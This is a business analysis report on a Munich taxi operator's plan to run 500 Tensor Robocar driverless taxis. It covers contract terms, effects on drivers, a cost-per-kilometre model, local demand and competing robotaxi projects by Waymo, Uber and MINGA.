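Keeping platforms out would make MTZ dependent on a single technology supplier. Today it can replace a Mercedes with a Toyota when prices rise. A Robocar's operating permit covers a specific combination of car and software, so MTZ could not keep the cars and install a competitor's system. Changing supplier would require new cars, a new permit and probably a new application for the operating area.

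This gives Tensor considerable power over the subscription price. MTZ can withdraw at the start, but after it has bought 500 cars and trained its staff, accepting a 20% price increase may be cheaper than buying a new fleet. MTZ also has limited bargaining power, since its 500 cars are about 6% of the 8,000 reservations and letters of intent that Tensor reports. Taxi companies could get better terms by negotiating together, and Beiner's positions in two associations might help to organise that. The associations' members would then have reason to ask whether MTZ would benefit from sales to them, since the target of 10,000 further cars is part of MTZ's own agreement.

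If Tensor went out of business, it would do MTZ more damage than a price increase. The computers are in the cars, so the fleet might still be able to drive the next morning. But nobody would correct software faults or defend the permit before the KBA, so MTZ would soon have to stop driverless service. Human drivers could use the folding steering wheel, but this is only a partial solution, because MTZ may need an approved operating area even to keep the cars registered.

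That loss would fall mainly on whoever owns the cars. Sustainability Online's *GreenMobility, Tensor sign letter of intent to roll-out autonomous vehicles* describes a plan for GreenMobility to buy its cars. If MTZ did the same, it would be left with cars whose most expensive feature no longer worked. If MTZ instead leased the cars and the lease ended when the software stopped, most of the loss would fall on the leasing company, which would presumably charge for the risk.

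MTZ would still be in a better position than a company that only parks and cleans cars for a platform. If Tensor failed, MTZ would keep its customers, licences and drivers, and could look for another supplier. Operator control is therefore worth having if MTZ keeps enough ordinary taxis to survive without Tensor and gets the right terms before it buys.

### What the contract should settle

| Term | What MTZ should ask for | What it guards against |
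|---|---|---|
| Service level | A minimum share of hours in which each car can drive, with refunds | Paying for cars that stand still |
| Price | A fixed period, then a cap on increases | A sharp rise once MTZ can't easily leave |
| Data access | Named data, in a usable format, including after the contract ends | Losing trip records or evidence after a crash |
| Use of data | Limits on what Tensor may share or use for other customers | Helping competitors in Munich |
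| Software updates | Notice, test results, a way back to the previous version and a minimum support period | Faults across the fleet, or cars that become obsolete early |
| Liability | Tensor pays for harm that its software causes and for lost income after a suspension | MTZ bearing the cost of faults it cannot prevent |
| Insurance | Proof that Tensor has enough cover, including for a fault in many cars | A claim against a company that cannot pay |
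| Exit | Buyback of cars, handover of records and a transition period | Being left with unusable cars |
| Insolvency | Access to software and documents, and a successor who can maintain them | Loss of the permit and of security updates |

A service level of 99% would allow more than 87 hours of failure a year. MTZ would barely notice those hours if they were spread over many nights. But if all 500 cars failed for three and a half days during the Oktoberfest, the service could still meet the contract's target for the year. MTZ should therefore set separate limits for fleet-wide failures and for failures on its busiest days.

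The data clause also has to be specific. The car's sensors produce more than 53 gigabits a second, or roughly 24 terabytes an hour, so MTZ could not sensibly store everything. It mainly needs trip records, fault reports and recordings from shortly before and after a crash. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, already gives users of connected products a right to much of the data that the maker can readily obtain. Tensor will want recordings to train its software. Since these would help improve the Robocar for every customer, possibly including a competitor in Munich, MTZ could ask for a lower subscription price in return.

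Software customers often arrange, through a trustee, to get access to the source code if the supplier becomes insolvent. That alone would do little for MTZ, because a taxi company cannot maintain self-driving software and the KBA must approve changes to it. The contract would have to name a company willing to take over as manufacturer, or at least require Tensor to set aside money for a transition. VinFast would be one candidate, since it builds the car and has its own Level 4 plans, but neither Tensor nor VinFast has announced such an arrangement.

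### Drivers and small owners

The trade has good reason to be sceptical of announcements like this one. Before 2025, when self-driving VW vans were already being tested in Munich, Taxi Times accused manufacturers and mobility companies of competing to name the earliest launch date, mainly to keep shareholders happy. The magazine thought it was far too early to write off the taxi, and it was right about the 2025 date it mocked. Mobileye and SIXT also missed the 2022 date they had promised for their service, since Dernbach reported the first customer rides in a self-driving car in Munich only in November 2026.

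MTZ's letter shows that at least one large operator now expects driverless taxis to come and would rather run them than compete against them. According to APA-OTS, Eveline Hruza, general secretary of the Viennese dispatch company Taxi 40100, calls adding a driverless car to its own fleet an obvious first step. The taxi owners who get their bookings from Taxi 40100 might disagree, because a dispatcher with its own driverless cars could be tempted to give those cars the best trips.

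Small owners could hardly run a Robocar alone, because someone with two taxis would need a technical supervisor, a qualified mechanic and a daily inspection, much like a company with 500. They could share a depot and control room through a cooperative or pay MTZ to provide them. But the Act requires each licence holder to operate for its own account, and a holder needs approval to transfer the management of the business to someone else. Many small owners may prefer to sell, and the price would depend on whether buyers still wanted the licences.

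Drivers have the most to lose. Operators and drivers have protested together against Uber, but operator control protects the company's income, not necessarily drivers' jobs. Taxi Berlin had 15,000 drivers for 5,700 cabs in 2014, or about 2.6 per cab. At that ratio, replacing 500 ordinary taxis would remove the work of about 1,300 people, many of them probably part-time. If one person could watch 20 cars, round-the-clock supervision would create about 120 jobs, plus others in cleaning, maintenance and roadside help. Only a minority of the drivers could move into these jobs.

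The effect would be smaller if MTZ added the Robocars to its fleet and kept its drivers, or introduced them as drivers retired. It could also use drivers for passengers who need help, for airport trips and in bad weather. The Reuters report on the agreement contains nothing about drivers' jobs, and MTZ has announced no guarantee for them. The trade unions' position on the plan is also unclear. If MTZ has a works council and more than 20 employees, German employment law would require it to discuss a change of this size with the council before carrying it out.

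## What 500 driverless taxis would cost and need to earn

Neither Tensor nor MTZ has published the price of a Robocar or the subscription fee, so any estimate of what the plan would cost has to start from assumptions. The example below uses amounts without VAT and an exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro. Its result is the cost of an occupied kilometre, which is a kilometre with a paying passenger on board:

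Cost per occupied kilometre = (vehicle + subscription + supervision + energy + cleaning + repairs + insurance) ÷ occupied kilometres

All the costs are for one year. They leave out dispatch, offices and depots.

### How many trips a car can make

Waymo publishes little about its fleet, but two sets of figures each work out to about 24 trips per car per day. *Driverless taxis are coming to Munich* (Esparza) gives totals of more than 3,000 vehicles and around 500,000 trips a week. For California, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 357,000 rides a week in September 2026. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's count of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles.

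Both fleet counts are minimums, so the true number of daily trips per car is probably a little lower. It could also fall if Waymo adds cars faster than it gains customers. The company had 4,000 cars in October 2026 and wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). The example therefore assumes 20 trips per car per day.

The length of a Munich taxi trip has to be estimated from Hamburg data. Statistikamt Nord's *Die wirtschaftliche Lage des Hamburger Taxengewerbes 2017* (2025) evaluates a sample of the city's taximeter records. In 2024, taxis from companies with more than one car earned €22.35 per trip and €1.49 per kilometre driven, which implies 15 kilometres of driving per trip. They had a passenger on board for 46.6% of that distance, or about 7 kilometres.

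At 20 trips a day of 7 kilometres each, a Robocar would drive 51,100 kilometres a year with passengers. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger, a slightly smaller share than for Hamburg's taxis. The example assumes exactly half, so the car would drive 102,200 kilometres a year in total.

### The yearly costs

#### The car

Juurikas (2025) estimates in *Lyft reserves hundreds of Tensor Auto robotaxis and integrates to make Lyft-ready* that a Robocar would cost $100,000 to $200,000, so 500 would cost $50 million to $100 million. That may be too low, since IMO cites a 2024 study that put robotaxis in general at more than $200,000 each.

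The example assumes a price of $150,000 per car, or about €130,000. If the car lasts five years and is then worth nothing, it loses €26,000 in value each year. Interest at 6% on an average debt of half the price adds almost €4,000 a year. At this pace, the car would drive more than 500,000 kilometres in five years, and a new model may not last that long. If it lasted only three years, each occupied kilometre would cost about 34 cents more.

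Munich no longer helps companies buy electric taxis. The City of Munich's *E-taxi support programme* offered up to €10,000 per car, plus a small bonus for early applicants, but closed to new applications on 31 December 2025. Even while it was open, it could have subsidised only about 30 of the 500 cars at the full rate, because the EU rules that applied to it limited such aid to €300,000 per company within three years.

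#### Supervision

With all 500 cars in service day and night and one supervisor for every 20 cars, MTZ would need 25 supervisors on duty at all times. A week has 168 hours, so covering each post takes 4.8 people working 35 hours a week, and covering all 25 takes 120. With one supervisor for every ten cars, MTZ would need 240 people. It would need more staff to cover holidays and sickness.

Supervision costs €7.2 million a year, or €14,400 per car, if each of the 120 positions costs €60,000 a year including employer contributions and cover for absences. MTZ could save some of this by running fewer cars at night. But €60,000 is low for an engineer in Munich, so the estimate is realistic only if trained dispatchers do most of the supervising.

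#### Energy, cleaning, repairs and insurance

The Robocar uses 28 kWh per 100 kilometres, judging by its battery capacity and range. With 10% added for charging losses and a price of 35 cents per kWh, its electricity costs €11,000 a year. The estimate allows €15 a day for cleaning.

Repair costs include the daily check that German law requires. If the check takes a mechanic half an hour at €40 an hour, it costs €7,300 per car each year. The example includes about the same amount for tyres, parts and the larger inspections.

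The subscription figure of €1,000 a month is an assumption, and the least certain number in the example. The insurance figure of €6,000 a year is also a guess, because insurers have no German claims record for driverless taxis.

### Compared with a taxi that has a driver

In Hamburg, a taxi from a company with several cars worked 3,519 hours in 2024 and made 4,375 trips, about 12 a day. These yearly figures come from only 153 taxis, so they are less reliable than the figures per trip. At 7 kilometres a trip, such a taxi drives about 30,600 kilometres a year with passengers.

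The German minimum wage has been €13.90 an hour since January 2026. Employer contributions, holidays and sick pay raise the cost of each hour worked to roughly €20, or €70,400 a year for one taxi. The other figures for a taxi with a driver assume an electric car that costs €50,000 and lasts five years.

| Yearly item | What it covers | Robocar | Staffed taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Loss of value and interest | €30,000 | €11,500 |
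| Subscription | Tensor's fee for the driving technology | €12,000 | None |
| Supervision or driver | People in the control room or at the wheel | €14,400 | €70,400 |
| Energy | Electricity, including for empty trips | €11,000 | €5,000 |
| Cleaning | Inside and outside | €5,500 | €1,500 |
| Repairs | Parts, tyres and inspections | €15,000 | €4,000 |
| Insurance | Liability and damage to the car | €6,000 | €4,500 |
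| Total | | €93,900 | €96,900 |
| Occupied kilometres | | 51,100 | 30,600 |
| Cost per occupied kilometre | | €1.84 | €3.17 |

The Robocar costs 42% less per occupied kilometre than the staffed taxi, although it costs almost as much per year. Nearly all the savings per kilometre come from the Robocar's extra trips. A staffed taxi could run around the clock too, but each extra hour would cost €20 in wages, whereas an extra hour in a Robocar costs little more than electricity and wear.

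PwC's *The Evolution of Shared Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), written with the University of St. Gallen, models the same comparison for Germany in 2035. For a fleet of 1,000 cars, it estimates that a driverless taxi would cost 76 to 87 cents per kilometre and a staffed one €1.49 to €2.49. These figures probably refer to all kilometres driven, because Hamburg's taxis took in only about €1.49 per kilometre on that basis. Calculated the same way, the example gives 92 cents for a driverless taxi, close to PwC's upper figure, and €1.48 for a staffed one, close to PwC's lower figure. PwC assumes much cheaper cars, at €28,000 to €42,000 before the self-driving equipment, but also ten more years of progress.

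In the study, the lowest cost is 76 cents a kilometre, for a technology company that does everything itself. When a taxi company looks after the customers, the cost is 85 or 87 cents. Control over the service may well be worth the extra cost of about ten cents a kilometre to MTZ, but a technology company with its own fleet could charge less and make the same profit.

PwC also estimates that driverless public transport will need half an employee per vehicle in 2035, which would mean 250 people for 500 cars. The example uses about 230 people, with 120 supervising the cars and 110 cleaning and checking them.

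### Which assumption matters most

In the next table, one assumption changes at a time. Energy costs and about half of the repair costs vary with distance, while the other costs stay the same.

| Assumption | Better case | Example | Worse case | Advantage over staffed taxi gone at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the car | $100,000: €1.64 | $150,000: €1.84 | $200,000: €2.03 | About $490,000 |
| Cars per supervisor | 40: €1.70 | 20: €1.84 | 10: €2.12 | 3.5 |
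| Trips per car per day | 24: €1.59 | 20: €1.84 | 10: €3.31 | 10.5 |

The number of trips affects the cost per occupied kilometre far more than the Robocar's price or the number of supervisors. Doubling the price from $100,000 to $200,000 adds 39 cents per occupied kilometre, and doubling the number of supervisors adds 28 cents. Halving the number of trips adds €1.47 and makes the Robocar more expensive than a taxi with a driver. The Robocar loses its cost advantage at 10.5 trips a day, slightly fewer than the Hamburg taxis make with drivers.

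Several assumptions could also be unfavourable at the same time. With a $200,000 car, ten cars per supervisor and 15 trips a day, an occupied kilometre would cost €2.96, only 21 cents less than in a staffed taxi. Rising wages would make the Robocar slightly more competitive. The minimum wage goes up to €14.60 in January 2027, which adds about 12 cents per occupied kilometre to the cost of the staffed taxi.

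At 20 trips a day, Tensor could charge a subscription of about €80,000 a year per car before the staffed taxi became cheaper. The assumed subscription is only €12,000, so how much of the saving MTZ keeps depends mainly on negotiation.

### Whether Munich has enough passengers

A 7-kilometre trip in Munich costs €24.60 without waiting time, under the fares that Landeshauptstadt München, the city administration, set from 1 July 2026. After 7% VAT, MTZ would keep €22.99, or €3.28 per kilometre. Each Robocar would need about ten such trips a day to cover the costs in the example. For 500 cars, that is about 5,000 trips a day and revenue of about €42 million a year, before MTZ pays for dispatch, offices and depots.

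At the assumed 20 trips per car a day, the 500 taxis would need 3.65 million trips a year. Hamburg's roughly 3,000 taxis made 9.63 million metered trips in 2024. If Munich's market is a similar size, MTZ would have to win more than a third of it or bring in people who don't take taxis today.

Taxi orders have also fallen considerably, especially for spontaneous trips, and are approaching the level of the Covid pandemic, according to a paper for the city council (Landeshauptstadt München, 2026). Regular bookings, such as patient transport, make up more of the work. This shift would hurt a driverless fleet, because spontaneous trips suit it best and patients often need a driver's help.

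Many of the lost customers have presumably moved to hire cars booked through apps such as Uber. The number of hire cars in Munich has grown from about 400 in 2015 to about 2,200. On one short test route they cost 3% more than a taxi on average, but on the other routes they were 18 to 35% cheaper.

A Robocar could compete with those prices on cost. Even at 35% below the taxi fare, MTZ would keep €2.13 per kilometre, which is more than the €1.84 in the example. But a fixed price for a booked trip may be at most 10% below the regulated fare, so MTZ could be unable to undercut Uber even if it had the cheapest cars in Munich. The city paper proposes minimum prices for hire cars, which would narrow the gap by raising hire-car prices.

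Fares may also come down. By law they must cover a taxi company's costs and a reasonable profit (Landeshauptstadt München, 2024), but the July 2026 fares cut the price per kilometre beyond the first seven from €2.70 to €2.50, and the fixed price between the airport and the main station from €106 to €96. If a Robocar can make long trips, it would earn less from them than it would have a year earlier.

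Los Angeles gives some reason for optimism. Waymo has found work for more than 900 cars there, in an operating area of more than 310 square kilometres, about the size of Munich. However, Los Angeles has much weaker public transport than Munich, and Waymo can lower its prices when demand is slow.

#### More than one city

If there is not enough demand in Munich to keep 500 cars busy, the plan allows MTZ to divide them among several cities. But MTZ would have to spend money in each new city before earning any fares there. BCG's *Here at Last the Evolution of the Robotaxi* estimates that entering a city takes up to two years and costs roughly $15 million to $30 million.

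Spread over five years, that would add 10 to 20 cents per occupied kilometre with all 500 cars in one city, or between 51 cents and €1.02 with 100 cars in each of five cities. At €1.02, it would cancel three-quarters of the advantage over a staffed taxi. Tensor might pay part of this, since it also needs the approvals and the test data. MTZ would still do better to build up its fleet in one city before it enters the next.

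### Cheaper cars

Other manufacturers quote far lower prices than the estimates for the Robocar. Tesla's Cybercab costs $29,990 plus a compulsory $3,600 a year for its autonomous features, according to *Tesla invites select customers to order their own driverless Cybercab* (Cabral, 2026). The Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai expects its 2027 vehicle, including the self-driving equipment, to cost less than 230,000 yuan (about €28,000) in China, according to *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis* (Pony.ai, 2026).

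| Car | Price | Yearly fee in the example | Cost per occupied kilometre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor Robocar | €130,000 (assumed) | €12,000 (assumed) | €1.84 |
| Pony.ai's 2027 vehicle | €28,000 | €12,000 (assumed) | €1.38 |
| Tesla Cybercab | €26,000 | €3,100 | €1.19 |

Neither low price applies directly to a German taxi. Tesla is offering the Cybercab to selected customers for personal use, and a fee meant for one owner's journeys may not cover a taxi that drives 280 kilometres a day. The car has only two seats, so a couple with a child would need a different taxi. It also has no steering wheel, which makes it harder to recover under German rules after a breakdown.

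Pony.ai's figure is what the company expects the vehicle to cost, not a price offered to taxi operators, who would also have to pay for Pony.ai's profit, transport and customs duties. The figure applies only to the Chinese version. Pony.ai plans a separate version for other countries, adapted to their rules, but has not given a price for it. Both cars would need the same German approvals as the Robocar.

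The Robocar could still quickly become an expensive choice. Pony.ai says it has cut the component cost of its driving equipment by 70% and that its cars already cover their costs in two large cities in southern China. If a competitor brought a €50,000 driverless taxi to Munich two years after MTZ bought 500 Robocars, MTZ would have three more years of payments on cars that cost more than twice as much. Buying 50 or 100 at a time would limit that risk, although Tensor would probably charge more per car for a smaller order.

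## Other driverless taxi projects in Munich

By early December 2026, three other groups were testing self-driving cars in Munich, and Uber had announced another project. All three groups still used safety drivers, and none charged for rides. MTZ and Tensor have announced no tests in the city, so they are behind these three groups.

| | Uber and Momenta | Waymo | Uber and Autobrains | MINGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
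| Driving system | Momenta | Waymo | Autobrains, on Nvidia computers | IAV |
| Car | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Volkswagen ID. Buzz |
| Customers | Uber | Waymo | Uber | MVG, with booking software from ioki |
| Area | Much of northern Munich | Tests in many districts, service area unclear | Unclear | Part of Gern |
| Number of cars | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Three |
| Safety driver | Yes | Yes | Very likely at first | Yes |
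| Passengers | Selected customers, free of charge | None yet | None yet | None yet |
| Next promised date | None | Paid public service towards the end of 2027 | None | Bus tests by mid-2027, no date for passengers in the vans |

### Uber with Momenta

Uber's pilot with the Chinese company Momenta is the only one of these projects that already carries passengers. *Uber, Momenta launch Robotaxi pilot operation in Munich* (Monika, 2026) reports that it began on 18 November 2026 and covers much of northern Munich, including the neighbourhoods around the Olympic Park. Customers who register in the Uber app may get a self-driving car when they order an ordinary UberX, Electric or Comfort ride.

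The pilot is not yet a full taxi service. Passengers can get in and out only at fixed stops, according to Schock (2026) in *Uber und Momenta starten Robotaxi-Pilot in München*, a blog post based on a report by the trade site CnEVPost. People with heavy luggage or difficulty walking may prefer to pay for a taxi that stops at the door. Schock found no price for a later service and no date for removing the safety driver.

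Uber and Momenta took 14 months from announcing their tests in September 2025 to carrying their first passengers, even with a safety driver. Momenta received its test permission from the KBA in July 2026, about four months before the launch. If MTZ and Tensor also took 14 months from signing their letter, they would carry their first test passengers around the end of 2027, when Waymo hopes to start selling driverless rides in Munich.

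Momenta's permission covers urban roads throughout Germany, so the company does not have to apply for each city separately. According to Holzer's *Waymo Begins Robotaxi Test Rides in Munich*, the German manufacturer Holon has had a nationwide test permission since the end of 2025. A similar permission would let Tensor test in Munich and Hamburg at the same time.

Momenta also has better access to money than Tensor. Its shares have traded on the Hong Kong stock exchange since July 2026, and it plans to spend about a fifth of the proceeds from the listing on bringing robotaxis to market, Schock writes. Its partners include Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Audi and Volkswagen.

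### Waymo

Waymo is the most dangerous competitor for MTZ because it already runs a large driverless business and has given a date for Munich. Waymo's *Servus München* (2026), published on 25 August, describes a gradual start. Employees first drive the cars by hand and map the streets in detail. Trained specialists then sit behind the wheel while the cars drive themselves. Waymo wants to offer paid rides to the public towards the end of 2027.

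*First Waymo Spotted in Munich* (Herger, 2026) reports that someone photographed a Waymo car with a safety driver in a Munich tunnel within a month of the announcement. The photo cannot show whether the car was driving itself. By late October, though, Herger described Waymo's testing in Germany as extensive.

This pace makes the Robocar's claimed ability to drive without detailed maps look less valuable. If Waymo needed only about two months to go from announcement to extensive testing, skipping the mapping would save Tensor a few months at most, while approval could take years.

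Waymo plans to open a public service 16 months after the announcement, which is ambitious given that MOIA still had safety drivers in Hamburg after more than three years. Waymo still needs an operating permit, and Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Fahrerlose Taxis in München* reports only that the company is working with the KBA and the state and city authorities to get its approvals.

Waymo has far more evidence on safety than its competitors. It serves the public in eleven American cities and regions, and its cars have driven more than 350 million kilometres without a human at the wheel. Waymo calculates that its cars have had 16 times fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. These are the company's own figures, and American streets have fewer cyclists and trams than Munich's. Still, Tensor has published nothing comparable for the Robocar.

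### Uber with Autobrains

Uber's second Munich project is much vaguer. In June 2026, Uber and the AI company Autobrains announced a fleet of Level 4 cars that would use Nvidia's computing platform. *Uber and Autobrains plan to test self-driving taxis in Munich*, a report from the news agency dpa in The Star, describes the make of car, fleet operator, test area and starting date as unclear.

The dpa report says it is unclear whether the first cars will have safety drivers, while OECD's *Uber, Autobrains, and NVIDIA Launch Robotaxi Pilot in Munich* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says they will. The summary is probably right, because a German test permit requires someone on site who can override the system.

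Autobrains wants its system to fit into ordinary production cars from makers such as Audi, BMW, Mercedes and Volkswagen. This could interest MTZ more than the pilot itself, because a taxi company could one day order a driverless version of a car its mechanics already know, and would have an alternative to Tensor. However, the manufacturer would have to get each new model approved, even if the system fitted into it easily.

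### MINGA

MINGA is a public transport research project with 16 partners, led by the city's mobility department. The engineering company IAV has equipped three Volkswagen ID. Buzz vans with sensors and driving software. The vans drive set routes in Gern, a neighbourhood north-west of the centre, with safety drivers and no passengers. The city's utility company and its transport subsidiary MVG have had permission for the tests since mid-August 2026.

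Once the vans drive reliably, the partners want to enlarge the area and add booking software from ioki, which combines the trips of several passengers in one van. Selected test users are supposed to ride later. People can already register, but there is no date for the first rides. The partners also plan to test a self-driving bus on a fixed route and a platoon of buses that follow one another closely by mid-2027.

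The MINGA vans are meant to take people to and from the underground, so they would compete with taxis mainly for short trips. They are unlikely to attract airport passengers with a lot of luggage. MINGA uses a different driving system from MOIA's vans in Hamburg, which use Mobileye's, so KBA approval of MOIA's version of the ID. Buzz would not cover the vans in Gern.

### Who runs the service

A driverless taxi service needs driving software, suitable cars, maintenance and a way to match cars with passengers. ABI Research points out that few companies can develop all of these themselves. The Munich projects divide the work in three ways.

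| | Technology company (Waymo) | Booking platform (Uber) | Local operator (MTZ, MVG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Its own | From Momenta or Autobrains | From Tensor or IAV |
| Bookings and customer data | Its own | Its own | Its own |
| Daily care of the cars | Its own local operation | Unclear in Munich | Its own |
| Main strength | Can improve software and service together | Has many customers and several suppliers | Knows the city and has staff there |
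| Main weakness | Has to build up depots and customers | Depends on others for cars and software | Depends on one supplier |

Waymo would have the most control over its operations because it can decide where to send its cars, correct a software fault and change the service without negotiating with a partner. But it is starting with no customers in Munich and has to set up depots and hire staff there.

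Uber already has the customers, and it can replace a poor driving system more easily than MTZ, which has only Tensor. With both Momenta and Autobrains in Munich, Uber could compare their cars on the same streets and give more trips to the better one.

MTZ's plan belongs with those of the local operators, but its daily business would resemble Uber's more than MVG's. Monika reports that Christoph Weigler, who runs Uber in Germany, expects self-driving cars and cars with drivers to work side by side on the platform. MTZ could do the same through its dispatch platform. Waymo has not announced any cars with drivers for trips that a driverless car cannot make, which gives MTZ and Uber an advantage, at least while the approved areas are small.

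#### Who holds the permission

MVG and the city's utility hold the test permission for MINGA, while Momenta holds the one for Uber's pilot. MTZ and Tensor will also have to decide which of them holds the permission. If Tensor held it, Tensor could also use it with another taxi company or with Lyft. If MTZ held it, MTZ would deal directly with the KBA and its staff would learn more, but it would need people who can plan and document the tests.

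The federal government is supporting MINGA with about €13 million, although the project involves only three vans, a bus and a platoon. IAV says the city is also making a major financial contribution. MTZ has announced no public funding, so it would presumably have to share the cost of tests with Tensor.

#### When a supplier becomes a competitor

In June 2026 Mobileye, which until then had supplied driving systems to other companies, announced that it would also run its own taxis. It plans to start with about 100 driverless cars in an American city in 2027 and wants roughly 17,000 over the following five years, according to The Next Web. Mobileye describes this as an extension of its partnerships and says it will keep supplying carmakers and transport companies.

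Its customers may disagree, since some could end up competing with their own supplier. MTZ faces the same risk, because Xiao's company ran its own robotaxis in Shenzhen and could do the same in Europe. MTZ could ask Tensor to promise not to offer its own rides in MTZ's cities while the subscription lasts.

### If a competitor starts first

#### Customers

Uber's pilot is unlikely to take much business from MTZ for now, because it carries selected existing Uber users between fixed stops. But it helps Uber learn which passengers accept a self-driving car and where they want to go.

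A paid Waymo service would be a far more serious problem for MTZ. If Waymo opened with 200 cars and each made 24 trips a day, about as many as its cars make in the United States, they would make 4,800 trips a day. That is almost as many as the 5,000 that MTZ's 500 Robocars would need to cover their costs in the earlier example. If Munich's taxi market is about as large as Hamburg's, Waymo's trips and the 5,000 MTZ needs would together make up more than a third of it. Some passengers would come from Uber, public transport or their own cars, but MTZ could hardly count on that.

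Waymo would probably attract tourists and people who book by app first. Hotels and clinics with accounts at MTZ have less reason to switch, particularly if their guests and patients need help. But some passengers would prefer no driver. In Waymo's announcement, the head of a guide dog school says that guide dog users face barriers in ordinary taxis and ride-hailing cars. If MTZ's drivers turn such passengers away, Waymo could win them long before the first Robocar arrives.

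#### Authorities

An earlier start by Waymo could also make approval easier for MTZ. The KBA would already have processed a complete application for an operating permit, and Bavaria's authority would have assessed Munich's tram crossings and narrow streets for a driverless car. MTZ could not reuse Waymo's documents, but officials would probably have a clearer idea of what to require.

Florian Herrmann, the head of the Bavarian State Chancellery, promised to cut red tape when he welcomed Waymo to Munich. Christian Hirte of the federal transport ministry was also pleased, but said Europe should develop and operate such technology itself. MTZ's plan would meet only half of that wish, because a Munich company would operate the taxis but the system is American and the car is built in Vietnam.

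#### Passengers

People in Europe still have few opportunities to use a self-driving car on public roads, as IMO noted in May 2026. Uber's pilot gives some of them a first ride, with a safety driver on board. If they enjoy it, MTZ will need to explain less to passengers later. Waymo could do even more to get people used to riding without a driver.

A bad accident could have the opposite effect, even if Tensor had nothing to do with it. The damage might not spread to the whole industry, though. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of the robotaxi company Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Waymo continued to operate there and has expanded greatly since.

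A competitor starting a few months earlier would probably help MTZ, because MTZ would benefit from the authorities' experience before many customers had changed their habits. A two-year lead would be much harder to make up, because by then Waymo could have contracts with hotels and its app would be on thousands of phones.

### The service that Mobileye and SIXT planned for 2022

On 7 September 2021, Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, and SIXT's co-chief executive, Alexander Sixt, announced a robotaxi service for Munich at the city's IAA motor show. Intel (2021) said rides would begin in 2022. Intel's subsidiary Mobileye would own the cars and SIXT would operate them. The partners hoped to expand to other German cities and European countries later in the decade.

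Autovista24's *Sixt to roll out robotaxis in 2022 pilot project* (2021) describes a plan to start with 25 Nio ES8s, six-seat Chinese electric SUVs that Mobileye had fitted with cameras, lidar and radar. From mid-2022 they would drive around the city centre with a human driver on board. Intel planned to begin with selected test passengers and move to commercial operation once the authorities approved it.

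The commercial service never opened. It is unclear when Mobileye and SIXT gave up the plan, and neither seems to have publicly explained why. The most likely reason is that Mobileye changed its strategy. CTech writes that until 2026 Mobileye worked in this market by supplying technology to other manufacturers, above all Volkswagen. ABI Research calls Mobileye's new plan for its own taxis a "pivot back", which implies that it had given up an earlier plan to run a service. After such a change, the Munich service could not have continued without a new owner for the cars.

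The technology probably also took longer than expected, since Mobileye was also delayed in Dallas, where German law does not apply. Its later plan with Lyft and the Japanese company Marubeni for a service there in 2026 had not led to any rides by June of that year, CTech reports.

#### What has changed since 2021

Some of the earlier obstacles are gone. When Gelsinger praised the new German law in 2021, the ordinance with the detailed rules was still about ten months away, so driverless commercial rides in the first half of 2022 were never realistic. Tensor, by contrast, knows which documents the KBA requires. But the missing rules can't explain why SIXT's customers were still waiting years later, when companies could already test with a safety driver.

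The Robocar may also be a better starting point than the Nio because Tensor designed it for driverless operation from the beginning. Mobileye had to add its system to a car that another company had designed for human drivers, and Mobileye's technology later went into Volkswagen's ID. Buzz instead.

Other causes could easily recur. Tensor's software may need more time, as Mobileye's did. Tensor could also change direction, as it did when it left China.

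In September 2021, the same month as the SIXT announcement, the American company Argo AI said it would test self-driving ID. Buzz vans in Munich. Volkswagen wanted to offer rides to the public by 2025, but Argo closed in October 2022 after Ford and Volkswagen stopped financing it. Volkswagen was large enough to continue with Mobileye's system. MTZ would find it much harder to replace its supplier if Tensor closed, and unlike SIXT in 2021, MTZ might own the cars.
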